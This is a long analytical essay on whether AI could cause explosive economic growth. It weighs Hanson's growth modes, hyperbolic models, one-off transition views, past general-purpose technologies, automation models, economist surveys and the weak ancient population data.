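Growth since 2000 is a fair test of the model because Hanson fitted it before he could know the result. The preferred version implies world growth of about 5% a year in 2000 and almost 6% by now, which would have roughly quadrupled output. The four-term version implies a little over a threefold rise. Output actually rose 2.4-fold, so both versions are well off, the preferred one more so. The preferred version also did worse when Hanson refitted both using only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, and the four-term version predicted 35-fold. The actual increase was 37-fold.

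The forecast of doublings in one to two weeks comes from the version with the poorer predictive record. If the industrial mode is today's growth of about 3% a year, industry sped up growth about 40-fold, not 145-fold. Another 40-fold increase would give a doubling time of about seven months. The precise forecast therefore fails, but the general conclusion holds because this is still far faster than explosive growth requires.

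The model also implies very little warning before a new growth mode. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode raises the world growth rate by less than 0.4% of its usual value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, which would take a 3% rate to about 3.2%. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. A reader of Hanson's blog post *Testing My Growth Model* complained that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, since most people who heard it will be dead before anyone can check it.

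### Few cases, many numbers and no law

The most obvious weakness is the small number of cases. Hanson's series contains two transitions in output, and its only figures for hunting before 10,000 BC are two population estimates. He calls the agreement between the three speed-ups remarkable, but one of them involves animal brains and another depends on an industrial doubling time that nobody has observed.

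Christiano mainly objects that Hanson's versions have too many adjustable numbers. Each has eight, while Roodman's equation has four. A model with more adjustable numbers spreads its probability over more combinations of values, so each combination starts with a lower probability. For example, if each of four extra numbers could plausibly have taken any of ten values, the best-fitting combination starts out 10,000 times less likely than the model as a whole, and its better fit has to make up for that.

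Another participant in the same discussion found this only mildly persuasive, because knowledge of what happened at each transition could easily outweigh a difference in complexity. Christiano accepts this point for farming. Total food is the food people find plus the food they grow, and growth can jump when the amount they grow becomes large. But he thinks that historians have too many explanations for the Industrial Revolution, and that many separate causes would tend to produce gradual change.

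Roodman's more technical objection is that a forecaster can make any curve fit the data, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, by calling the remaining gaps "error". To compare curves properly, the forecaster has to specify how the errors arise and then check that they behave that way. Hanson reports average errors of under 2% for his versions and 10% for a simple hyperbola, but he doesn't model how a shock such as a plague would affect later growth. His comparison is therefore weak evidence against Roodman's version of the hyperbola, which models those effects.

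Roodman also objects that no law produces the steps. Taken literally, the sum of exponentials means that the beginnings of farming and industry already existed among our ancestors two million years ago and took different lengths of time to become visible. He would prefer an equation in which the economy's current state determines what happens next, but he has seen no simple one that produces growth in episodes. More complicated models do, such as Day and Walter's in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, which combines population, technology and social infrastructure and is used to calculate the chances that an economy will switch from one phase to another. This partly answers Roodman, although a model that can produce many kinds of history is hard to test against the one that occurred.

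Replacing the smooth curve with steps still leads to a prediction of infinite output. If each mode lasts about eight doublings and is about 150 times faster than the one before, a mode with a two-week doubling time ends after about 16 weeks. The following mode doubles about every two hours and ends within a day. Infinitely many modes would fit into the next few days, so Hanson's pattern must break down at some point, as the hyperbola must. Hanson expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

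### The Industrial Revolution as a one-off transition

Someone can accept that growth changed abruptly around 1800 without expecting it to change again. On the one-off view, the Industrial Revolution was a single change in how growth works, not part of a longer acceleration. It may have happened because a barrier fell, the economy passed a tipping point, or a new feedback loop began. Garfinkel leans towards this view. He says most prominent economic historians seem to hold it, citing Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen, but adds that he has not read widely in the field.

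Garfinkel argues in part that growth had different sources before and after the change. From about 200 to 1800 AD, China grew largely by adopting new crops (early-ripening rice and later American plants), starting to farm marshes and hillsides, and improving its markets. Better machines seem to have mattered much less. Almost all energy also came from plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals. A waterwheel could only drive a mill near the river. Fossil fuels, and later ways of storing and transmitting power, removed that limit.

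Garfinkel also points to large differences in growth rates between modern countries. For much of its history, South Korea's economy has grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's, despite many similarities between the two. If bad institutions can hold growth down that much in one country, some barrier could once have held it down everywhere.

Christiano replies that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all change together. Coal is a poor candidate for this common cause because it mattered little to growth until the nineteenth century, and growth had already been rising for some time. Garfinkel answers that, whatever the reason, the changes did happen within the same few centuries, and that historians often link them in a chain of causes. Allen's version starts with high British wages and cheap coal. Garfinkel admits that these accounts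 are never fully satisfying.

### How a threshold can produce a sudden change

A model by Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, shows how steady technical progress can produce an abrupt change in growth without many causes having to coincide. People can make the same product in two ways. The "Malthus" technique, which resembles a family farm, needs land. The "Solow" technique, which resembles a factory, needs only workers (N) and capital (K), such as buildings and machines. With the values that Hansen and Prescott chose, output is

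- Malthus technique: A_M × K^0.1 × N^0.6 × land^0.3
- Solow technique: A_S × K^0.4 × N^0.6

A_M and A_S are the productivity of each technique. In each 35-year generation, A_M rises by 3.2% and A_S by 51.8%.

At first, everyone uses the Malthus technique. As in any Malthusian economy, population absorbs the gains, so the wage (w) and the cost of renting capital (r) stay constant. A factory becomes profitable only when

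A_S > (r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6

The right-hand side is the lowest cost of the workers and capital needed to make one unit of output in a factory whose productivity is 1. It stays constant while A_S rises, so A_S must eventually exceed it. Suppose a factory's costs are at first ten times the value of what it makes. A_S rises about eightfold in five generations, which is not enough. By the sixth generation it has risen about twelvefold, and people start to build factories.

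In the simulation, the share of workers and capital in the Malthus sector then falls below 1% within three generations. Population growth no longer holds down income, because factories don't depend on a fixed supply of land, and income per person eventually doubles every generation. Tastes, policy and the rate at which each technique improves stay the same throughout.

The model's main features match English history reasonably well. Real wages in 1264 were about the same as their average for 1750–1800. Between 1410 and 1510, after the Black Death, population was about a third below trend and wages were more than 50% above normal, as Malthus would have predicted. Output per hour rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989. The model also predicts that land will become less important, and in the United States the value of farmland fell from 88% of yearly output in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

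Some of this agreement comes from how Hansen and Prescott set up the model. They chose the growth rate of A_S to match growth after the Second World War and took the response of population to income from historical data. Their strangest assumption is that factory productivity improves by about 1.2% a year for centuries before anyone builds a factory, and they don't explain where those improvements come from. The model therefore explains why a change could be sudden, but not when it should happen or how fast growth should be afterwards.

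The main lesson for forecasting is that growth figures from before the threshold contain no sign that it is approaching. An economist one generation earlier would have seen constant wages and slow population growth, just as in the previous thousand years. The model has only one transition because it has only two techniques. A third technique that needed neither land nor human workers could cause another, and past growth figures would again contain no sign of it. So the one-off view, at least in this form, removes the historical reason to expect another jump but doesn't rule one out.

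### Growth that fades after the step

A pessimistic variant of the one-off view holds that the number of transformative inventions is finite and that people made most of them in the past 200 years. Output then follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. In the standard form of such a curve,

growth rate = g × (1 − output ÷ ceiling)

where g is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% of g. At half the ceiling, it has fallen to half of g. An S-curve is therefore almost impossible to distinguish from permanent exponential growth until output is a substantial fraction of its maximum.

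Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, points out that every individual improvement eventually stops adding to growth, which is a reason to take fading seriously. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain a great deal, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has one. Likewise, a government can't cut a tariff below zero. In Howes's account, growth looks exponential when such improvements follow one another closely and seems to stop when they are far apart, so continued growth depends on a steady supply of new ones. An improvement's effect also depends on the size of its sector. Even an astonishing advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected the economy, which was mostly farming.

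Growth can also slow without hitting a ceiling. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) finds that total factor productivity (output growth not explained by more land, labour or capital) rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but only 1% a year once it reaches 200. Philippon's model suggests that in the distant past the size of the yearly gain occasionally changed. Each increase in the gain would raise the growth rate, which would then decline slowly until the next increase.

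Garfinkel mentions a similar story in which growth declined within the hunting and farming eras until a breakthrough revived it. He thinks the most likely alternative to the hyperbola is that growth in each earlier era followed no simple pattern but stayed below a rough upper limit, which rose when the era changed.

| View | Expected growth | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's modes | Roughly steady, then a sudden jump to doublings in weeks or months | Many more doublings without a jump |
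| One-off transition | Close to the modern rate | A lasting jump in world growth |
| Single S-curve | Falling towards zero | Many more decades of growth at the modern rate |
| Repeated steps that fade | Falling until the next breakthrough | Constant growth rates between breakthroughs |

### What two past jumps say about a third

Garfinkel does not think abandoning the hyperbola makes another acceleration unlikely. He argues that if growth has jumped twice, a forecaster who knows nothing else should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, though the exact figure depends on the forecaster's prior assumptions. Davidson similarly argues that because growth has increased greatly in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, forecasters should give some probability to its doing so again.

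The simplest way to put a number on this is Laplace's rule of succession:

chance of a jump in the next trial = (jumps so far + 1) ÷ (trials so far + 2)

Both completed eras ended in a jump, so if each era is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 3/4 chance that the present one will too. But this is close to circular, because historians decide where an era ends by looking for a jump. With only two trials, the prior also has a very large effect. Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of a jump in any trial. A sceptic who initially expects one jump in every 100 trials would add 100 to the denominator instead of 2, and get 3/102, or about 3%.

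Fixed periods avoid the circularity, but someone has to choose the unit. In Hanson's preferred version, world product has doubled about 27 times since 2 million BC, including growth up to 2026. At 3% a year, it will double about four more times in the next hundred years. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the first of these doublings passes without a jump is 26/29. If there has still been no jump, the chances for the next three are 27/30, 28/31 and 29/32. Multiplying all four gives a 66% chance of no jump and therefore a 34% chance of at least one.

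| Trial | Trials so far | Chance of a jump in the next 100 years, Laplace's rule | Same, sceptic's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century since 2 million BC | about 20,000 | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| Century since 10,000 BC | 120 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Doubling of world product | 27 | 34% | 9% |

Estimates based on the same two jumps differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Changing the prior affects them much less than changing the unit, except when there are few trials.

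Christiano counts in doublings rather than years, because he thinks the wait before an acceleration tends to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. Doublings seem the better choice. If accelerations come from people trying new things, there were far fewer chances for one in a century when a few hundred thousand hunters lived much as their grandparents had than in the past century. Counting in years makes sense mainly if accelerations come from outside the economy, such as from a change in climate. Christiano adds that several decades of slowing growth should make continued stagnation more likely than a simple count suggests.

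Even when the forecaster measures time in doublings of the economy, Garfinkel's better-than-even odds apply to a long period. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of another jump passes 50% only after seven or eight more doublings, or 165 to 190 years at 3% growth. Under the sceptic's prior, it takes about 33 doublings. The economy would then be more than eight billion times its present size, and it might well reach physical limits before that. For the next hundred years, the count supports a chance of somewhere between 10% and 35% for a jump of unknown size, from any cause.

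## Steady modern growth and past technologies as the guide

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of an article by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, includes a chart that starts in 1870 and shows average growth of about 2% a year since then. Incomes collapsed in the Great Depression and recovered during and after the Second World War, but a 2% trend line fits the whole 150 years rather well. Americans adopted electricity, cars, aeroplanes, computers and the internet in that time, and it is hard to tell from the chart when any of them arrived.

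A forecaster who uses this record as the reference class expects growth to continue at a similar rate. At 2% a year, US income per person would be about 60% higher in 2050 than in 2026, whereas at 30% a year it would be more than 500 times higher.

### The best-measured class

One argument for using only the modern record is that its data are better. Statisticians have measured American output directly for most of the past century, and censuses and business records survive from earlier decades, whereas researchers have to infer ancient output from rough population estimates. The modern record also covers an economy much like today's, with company laboratories, mass schooling and families who don't have more children when they get richer.

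American growth is especially useful because the United States has been at the frontier, where growth comes mostly from new techniques, while a poorer country can grow very fast for a while by adopting techniques from abroad. Output per person is a better guide than total output because AI's effect on growth depends on how it changes technique.

The 150 yearly figures are much weaker evidence than 150 independent cases would be, because they all describe one economy and each year's output depends heavily on the year before. Forecasters also chose the United States knowing that it had stayed in the lead. The averages of 1.7% and 2% come from different series, but together they suggest that growth was somewhat slower before 1870 than after. Output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year since, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). Still,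 both changes are smaller than one percentage point, whereas explosive growth would be about fifteen times the trend.

### How long steam, electricity and computers took

Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because many industries can use them and they raise productivity throughout the economy. All three took decades to have that effect.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam brought substantial gains only after 1830, according to Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025). James Watt's first commercial engines had started work more than 50 years earlier, in 1776. The industries that used steam early on were too small a part of the British economy for their progress to affect it much.

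Electricity took about 30 years to produce large gains in factories. Factory owners at first swapped a steam engine for a large electric motor that drove the same central shaft. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which often meant waiting for the old building to wear out.

Computers took a long time to raise productivity growth. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom didn't come until the late 1990s.

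Estimates of the eventual gains exist for two of the three technologies. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who use electricity in 1920s Europe and digital technology in the United States around 2000 as models for AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of the gain in total factor productivity for the late 1990s only.

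| Technology | Approximate wait | Added productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | More than 50 years from Watt's first commercial engines | Little before 1830 |
| Electricity | 30 years | 1.3 points (Europe, 1920s) |
| Computers | 25 years from the first microprocessor | 0.8 points (United States, around 2000); 0.65 points of total factor productivity (late 1990s) |

The length of each wait depends on which invention we count from. Counting from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s would add about 20 years to the last wait. But computers seem to have taken effect faster than steam, and Kishtainy thinks AI may take effect faster still.

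As a reference class, these technologies suggest that AI will raise annual growth by perhaps one percentage point for about a decade, after a delay of a few decades at most. Goldman Sachs used the same pattern when it forecast that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual American labour productivity growth. It estimates that productivity booms begin about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses have adopted the technology.

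### Why the boosts did not raise the trend

The growth trend is about where it was in 1900, although electricity may have added more than a percentage point a year and computers nearly as much. Charles Jones's explanation resembles Howes's account of improvements that fade. Ideas for better steam engines were running out when electricity arrived, and ideas for better electrical machinery were running out when computers did. Each new technology kept growth from falling. In what Jones calls the pessimistic scenario, AI does the same and keeps growth at 2% for another fifty years.

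ITIF, an American technology-policy institute, gives a similar account in terms of long waves. Once a general-purpose technology is good and cheap enough, the economy grows strongly for 20 to 30 years, then slumps when nearly everyone has the technology. On this view, growth has been slow since 2007 because the economy is between two waves.

The flat trend therefore shows only that new sources of growth were about as large as the old ones that were fading. Electricity could still have had a large effect, because growth without it might have fallen to 1%. It is unclear why the new sources matched the fading ones so closely for 150 years, and a forecaster who can't explain the match has less reason to expect it to continue.

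### The argument from past technologies

Even so, the record supports a simple argument. People have invented many useful things in two centuries, some of them astonishing at the time, and growth at the frontier stayed close to 2%. AI is another useful invention, so it probably won't raise growth much above 2% either.

The strength of this argument depends on which inventions count. If they all do, thousands have failed to speed up growth, so AI's chance starts close to zero and the argument is overwhelming. But nobody expected inventions like the zip fastener to transform the world economy. AI most resembles a narrower class, which includes electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers. If only those four count, all of them failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next such technology a chance of 1/6. Adding steam, and crediting it with the industrial take-off, raises the chance to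 2/7. The argument is therefore fairly weak when based on this narrower class.

Computing is the most informative case because AI developed directly from it. Nordhaus (2017) calculates in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Yet economic growth did not accelerate. Nordhaus's explanation is that production also needs labour, energy and materials, and if information can't easily replace them, making it cheaper matters less and less.

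We can check this against spending patterns. When something gets much cheaper, people may buy so much more that their total spending on it rises, or they may buy a little more and spend the savings elsewhere. In the first case, the fast-improving industry comes to dominate the economy and raises growth. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012 and found mostly the second pattern.

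*Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones's review of Davidson's report, describes an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018 with a single combine harvester. Corn is now so cheap that such harvests barely affect GDP, and agriculture's share of output has fallen from about half to a couple of percent. The economy comes to consist of whatever people want but can't yet make efficiently. Self-driving cars would save the driver's labour, but adding more of them would not get a passenger across town any faster.

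Benjamin Jones also objects to how Davidson uses the older record. Davidson treats a tenfold rise in growth, from 3% to 30% a year, as possible because growth has already risen tenfold once, from 0.3% to 3%. Jones argues that this ratio depends on the figure chosen for ancient growth. If that figure were 0.03%, the same history would show a hundredfold rise and seem to support a forecast of 300% a year. In percentage points, the past increase is about 3 with either starting figure, and nothing in history resembles an increase of 27 points.

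In the exchange with Benjamin Jones, Davidson imagines two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so a rise to 3% is conceivable. The other says that history supports an increase of only 0.3 points and that an economy doubling every 25 years is absurd. The second economist would have been wrong. The example is a good reply to anyone who calls 30% growth impossible, but it relies on the one occasion when the second economist's cautious rule failed badly. The same rule would have worked well in most other centuries.

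### What changes when machines can replace workers

In 1965, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can do. He also predicted that productivity would keep rising without greatly accelerating. Nordhaus, who is sceptical that any acceleration is near, thinks these two predictions conflict, because productivity growth would probably rise sharply if computers could do everything.

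In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reply to the argument from past technologies. They accept that a new technology, if we know nothing else about it, has a low chance of causing explosive growth. Fusion power would be valuable, for example, but they don't expect it to make the economy grow at 30% a year. They argue that AI capable of nearly all human work is different because of the role labour plays in growth.

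In a standard production function, output is Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where A is technique, L is labour and K is capital, such as machines and buildings. An economy can invest its output in more capital, but it can't manufacture more workers. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, so further investment adds less and less output, and growth depends on better technique. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all improved capital or technique but left this limit in place. If AI systems can do the work of labour, investment can double labour and capital together, which doubles output, and the returns to investment stop shrinking.

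Even with no improvement in technique, an economy of this kind could grow explosively if artificial workers were cheap enough. With American figures for labour and capital, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They take a middling estimate of the computation a human brain performs and 2023 hardware prices, which gives a cost of about $15,000. The economy then needs to invest 20% of its output, which is ordinary. But if the brain performs ten times as much computation, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Falling hardware prices would close that gap in about eight years at the rate the paper cites. The calculation leaves out robot bodies, and a single spot-welding robot cost around $100,000.

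They therefore accept the low starting probability for technologies in general, but think specific evidence about AI outweighs it. They judge it very unlikely that the argument from past technologies would, by itself, prove decisive against explosive growth. Taking all objections together, they give explosive growth this century about even odds, assuming AI that can do nearly all human work.

Erdil and Besiroglu's best evidence for explosive growth is that almost every standard growth model allows it once machines replace nearly all labour. This agreement is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because the models share most of their structure and economists fitted them to economies in which nobody could manufacture workers. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they are extrapolating beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested the models. But sceptics who use past technologies as their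 reference class are extrapolating too, since none of those technologies could do nearly all human work. Both sides have to decide whether that difference matters, and the growth models at least give a reason to think it does.

### How much depends on the last few tasks

"Nearly all" human work is a hard condition to meet. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Jones calls such tasks weak links, because production can't go faster than its slowest essential step.

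Suppose output depends on many equally important tasks that substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 (at 0 they could not replace each other at all). If machines do some of these tasks in unlimited amounts and all workers move to the remaining share f, output rises by a factor of (1/f)². Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by 4, and automating 90% multiplies it by 100.

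*Explosive growth from AI automation* uses the hundredfold figure to argue that growth could be explosive even if people still do a tenth of tasks. Whether it is depends on how long the change takes. A hundredfold rise means growth of about 31% a year if it takes 17 years, but less than 5% if it takes a century. If firms automate the same number of tasks every year for 35 years, growth from this source starts at about 5% a year and passes 30% only in the last four years. A long period of unremarkable growth would therefore be weak evidence about how the process ends.

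Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how automation worked in the past. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later because the machine improves faster than the worker, by what they estimate is 3 percentage points a year or more. After 20 years, the machine is at least 1.8 times as productive as it would have been if it had improved at the worker's rate. This is another reason large gains arrive decades after an invention.

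Jones and Tonetti also estimate what would have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines, workers and everything else improved as they actually did. By 2023, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have been missing. On this evidence, steady modern growth came mostly from continuous automation. The figure warrants some caution, because Jones and Tonetti had to ask ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when.

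In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. So even within one model, the forecast drawn from the modern record depends on whether the right reference class is all American industries or the one industry that AI came from.

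### Steady growth from a rising number of researchers

The steady 2% trend depended on a growing number of researchers. Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2024) traces income per person to ideas and, like Kremer's model, traces ideas to the number of people. The number of researchers has risen greatly over the past century, but growth did not rise with it because each further idea became harder to find.

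The equation for new ideas in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper shows how the two forces can cancel out:

growth rate of technique = constant × R^λ ÷ A^φ

R is research effort and A is the level of technique. The exponent λ says how much extra effort helps, and φ how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the growth rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow at the same pace, and so

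growth of technique = (λ/φ) × growth of research effort

The paper cites an American estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ. At that value, technique can grow by 1% a year, about the recent American rate, only if research effort grows by about 3% a year, doubling every 22 years. If research effort stopped growing, the growth rate of technique would halve in about 32 years (taking λ as 1).

This makes the modern record a weaker guide, since future growth could be either slower or faster. Countries can't keep raising the share of their people who do research forever, and population growth is slowing, so without AI the equation implies growth below 2%. Anyone who forecasts another century of 2% growth is therefore assuming a new source of researchers. But if AI systems can do research and their combined effort doubles every two years, technique would eventually grow by about 12% a year, eleven times as fast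 as it does now.

That calculation treats AI researchers as full substitutes for human ones. Benjamin Jones doubts they would be, because theories need new data and experiments take time. An AI physicist that needed a larger particle collider would have to wait years for it, as human physicists do.

### What economists now forecast

Most economists' forecasts stay close to the modern trend. Cunningham lists 14 estimates, published between 2023 and 2025, of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Some are for total factor productivity and others for output per hour or GDP, but 12 of them are below 3 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

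The lowest estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He puts the average saving in labour costs on those tasks at 27%. After allowing for costs other than labour, he gets a productivity gain of at most 0.71% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. Aghion and Bunel put other published figures into the same formula and got 0.68% a year, nearly ten times as much.

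The estimate of 30 points comes from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI in which AI takes over most tasks within two decades. Erdil, its lead author, does not expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years. Acemoglu's formula can't produce explosive growth with any plausible inputs for a single decade, while GATE produces it with its default settings. The two mostly estimate different things, because Acemoglu assumes AI affects a small part of the economy and GATE assumes it eventually does most of the work.

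Karger and colleagues separated these questions in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked for forecasts of American GDP growth, first overall and then assuming "rapid" AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now, though businesses may be slow to adopt it. The ranges in the table run from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

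| Group | Growth per year, 2045–49 | Same, if AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Forecasters with strong track records | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' 2.5% is optimistic by official standards, since two standard long-range projections for the same years are 1.3% and 1.6%. They gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, but assuming it will happen raises their central forecast by only one percentage point, so news of faster AI progress should barely affect it. An analysis of the answers confirms that respondents disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, whereas Cunningham had argued that economists mostly disagree about how capable AI will become.

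When economists explained why they expected so little from such capable machines, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, and compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They were using past technologies as their reference class even for AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Consistent with this, they expect 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 in the rapid scenario, down from 62% today. People would still do much of the work in that economy, so their forecast never meets the condition in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument.

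The survey is good evidence of what economists think, although only about 3% of invited experts completed it. It is weaker evidence of what will happen, because the respondents had the same historical record as everyone else and nobody has a track record of forecasting this kind of change.

AI could be adopted slowly and still be a major technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, which they regard as both transformative and normal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They add that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended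 research, and that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the best agents produced in their first tests.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. Unlike many sceptics, they also ask whether trials could become faster, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations. They don't forecast growth, and their argument is compatible with quite a wide range of growth forecasts.

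For growth, it matters whether a delay happens once or recurs. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings for electric motors only once, and a delay of that kind postpones a boom without making it smaller. But every new drug needs its own trial, however quickly AI finds it, and a step like that can limit growth for as long as it remains slow.

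## Whether data from before 1700 can decide between these views

The hyperbolic curve and the one-off transition differ most in what they imply about the farming era. If growth rises with the size of the economy, it should have sped up between 5000 BC and 1700, as the population rose from roughly 5 million to 600 million. If the Industrial Revolution was a single change, growth in those millennia could have been flat or fluctuated without any trend. Both views fit the fast growth since 1700, so a reliable record of the earlier period would do a lot to settle the argument, but nearly all the long-run figures come from a few rough sources.

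### Where the old figures come from

Kremer took his oldest population figures from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, and most of the rest, covering 10,000 BC to 1900, from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Hanson dismissed Deevey's figures as speculations and used genetic studies instead. But a commenter under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out that these studies estimate "effective" population, which reflects genetic diversity and can fall sharply while the number of people rises, for example when one tribe wipes out another and takes its land.

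De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, estimated output from Kremer's population figures. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed the same relationship held earlier and used it to infer income from population growth. This gives incomes of about $330 to $530 a year before 1500, in 1990 dollars. The income figures for those centuries therefore add no evidence to the population figures and can't be used to check them.

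De Long's preferred series also multiplies growth in income per person since 1800 by about four, because roughly three-quarters of what people now buy did not exist then. He calls this adjustment somewhat arbitrary. It adds about two doublings of world product to the industrial era, and Hanson fitted his growth modes to the adjusted series.

The other main series comes from Angus Maddison, an economist who compiled the best-known estimates of past GDP. He put most ancient incomes near $400 a head, close to bare subsistence. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, found no other serious attempts to estimate world growth over such a long period. But Maddison also relied heavily on the atlas for dates before 1500. Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every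 Country in the World* (2021) calculates that Maddison changed only 23% of the atlas's country figures for the year 1000 and 40% for 1500.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that De Long's figures fit a scale effect (B) of about 0.5 to 0.75, and Roodman's estimate of 0.55 falls within that range. This agreement is weak evidence that the series are right, because both depend on much the same guesses about population. De Long himself warns that the population estimates are not necessarily correct just because they are similar.

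### How the atlas arrived at its numbers

Roodman notes in his summary for Open Philanthropy that ancient China and Rome conducted censuses. For most of the world, though, McEvedy and Jones had almost no data to work with, and they admitted that they had occasionally "pulled the figures out of the sky."

Guinnane reconstructs how McEvedy and Jones estimated historical populations. Sometimes they worked backwards from a country's first census. Other times they estimated how many people its type of economy could support, or assumed it grew at the same rate as its neighbours. They give Afghanistan half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. For Burma, they cite a count of houses from 1783 and censuses from 1871, but give populations back to 400 BC. In 35% of the countries they cover, the population doubles between the years 1 and 1000.

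The atlas is unreliable even for England, one of the best-documented countries. It shows the population growing by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, but later historians, using records of births and deaths, found a slight decline.

The figures for the distant past are worse. As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's estimates for the period from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

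### What a regression finds before 1700

Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to population estimates starting in 10,000 BC, then refitted it as he moved the end date closer to the present. The estimate of B is not significantly above zero until the data reach about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

This result counts against Kremer's value of 1, but it doesn't show that growth was exponential, because the interval includes 0.43, one of Roodman's estimates for world output, as well as zero. Garfinkel accepts Roodman's criticism that he concentrates on testing whether B is 1, when any value above zero would eventually produce an explosion.

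Averages calculated from Kremer's table show why the regression finds so little.

| Period | Population at start and end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 million | 0.0045% |
| 5000 BC to year 1 | 5 to 170 million | 0.071% |
| Year 1 to 1700 | 170 to 610 million | 0.075% |
| 1700–1900 | 610 million to 1.6 billion | 0.49% |

If B were 0.55, average growth would have been about four times as fast from year 1 to 1700 as in the previous 5,000 years. In these estimates, the two rates were almost the same. Kremer's own averages show growth doubling after year 1 only because his average for the earlier period includes the very slow growth before 5000 BC.

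Garfinkel's result also depends on those first 5,000 years when he weights each growth rate by the length of its interval. This weighting makes sense because an average over 5,000 years smooths out more wars and plagues than an average over 50, and Kremer found that the errors in his own regressions shrink with interval length in roughly the expected way. With the weighting, B is significantly above zero for most end dates. But the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC has about 43% of the weight in data up to 1700, and when Garfinkel removes it, B is again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

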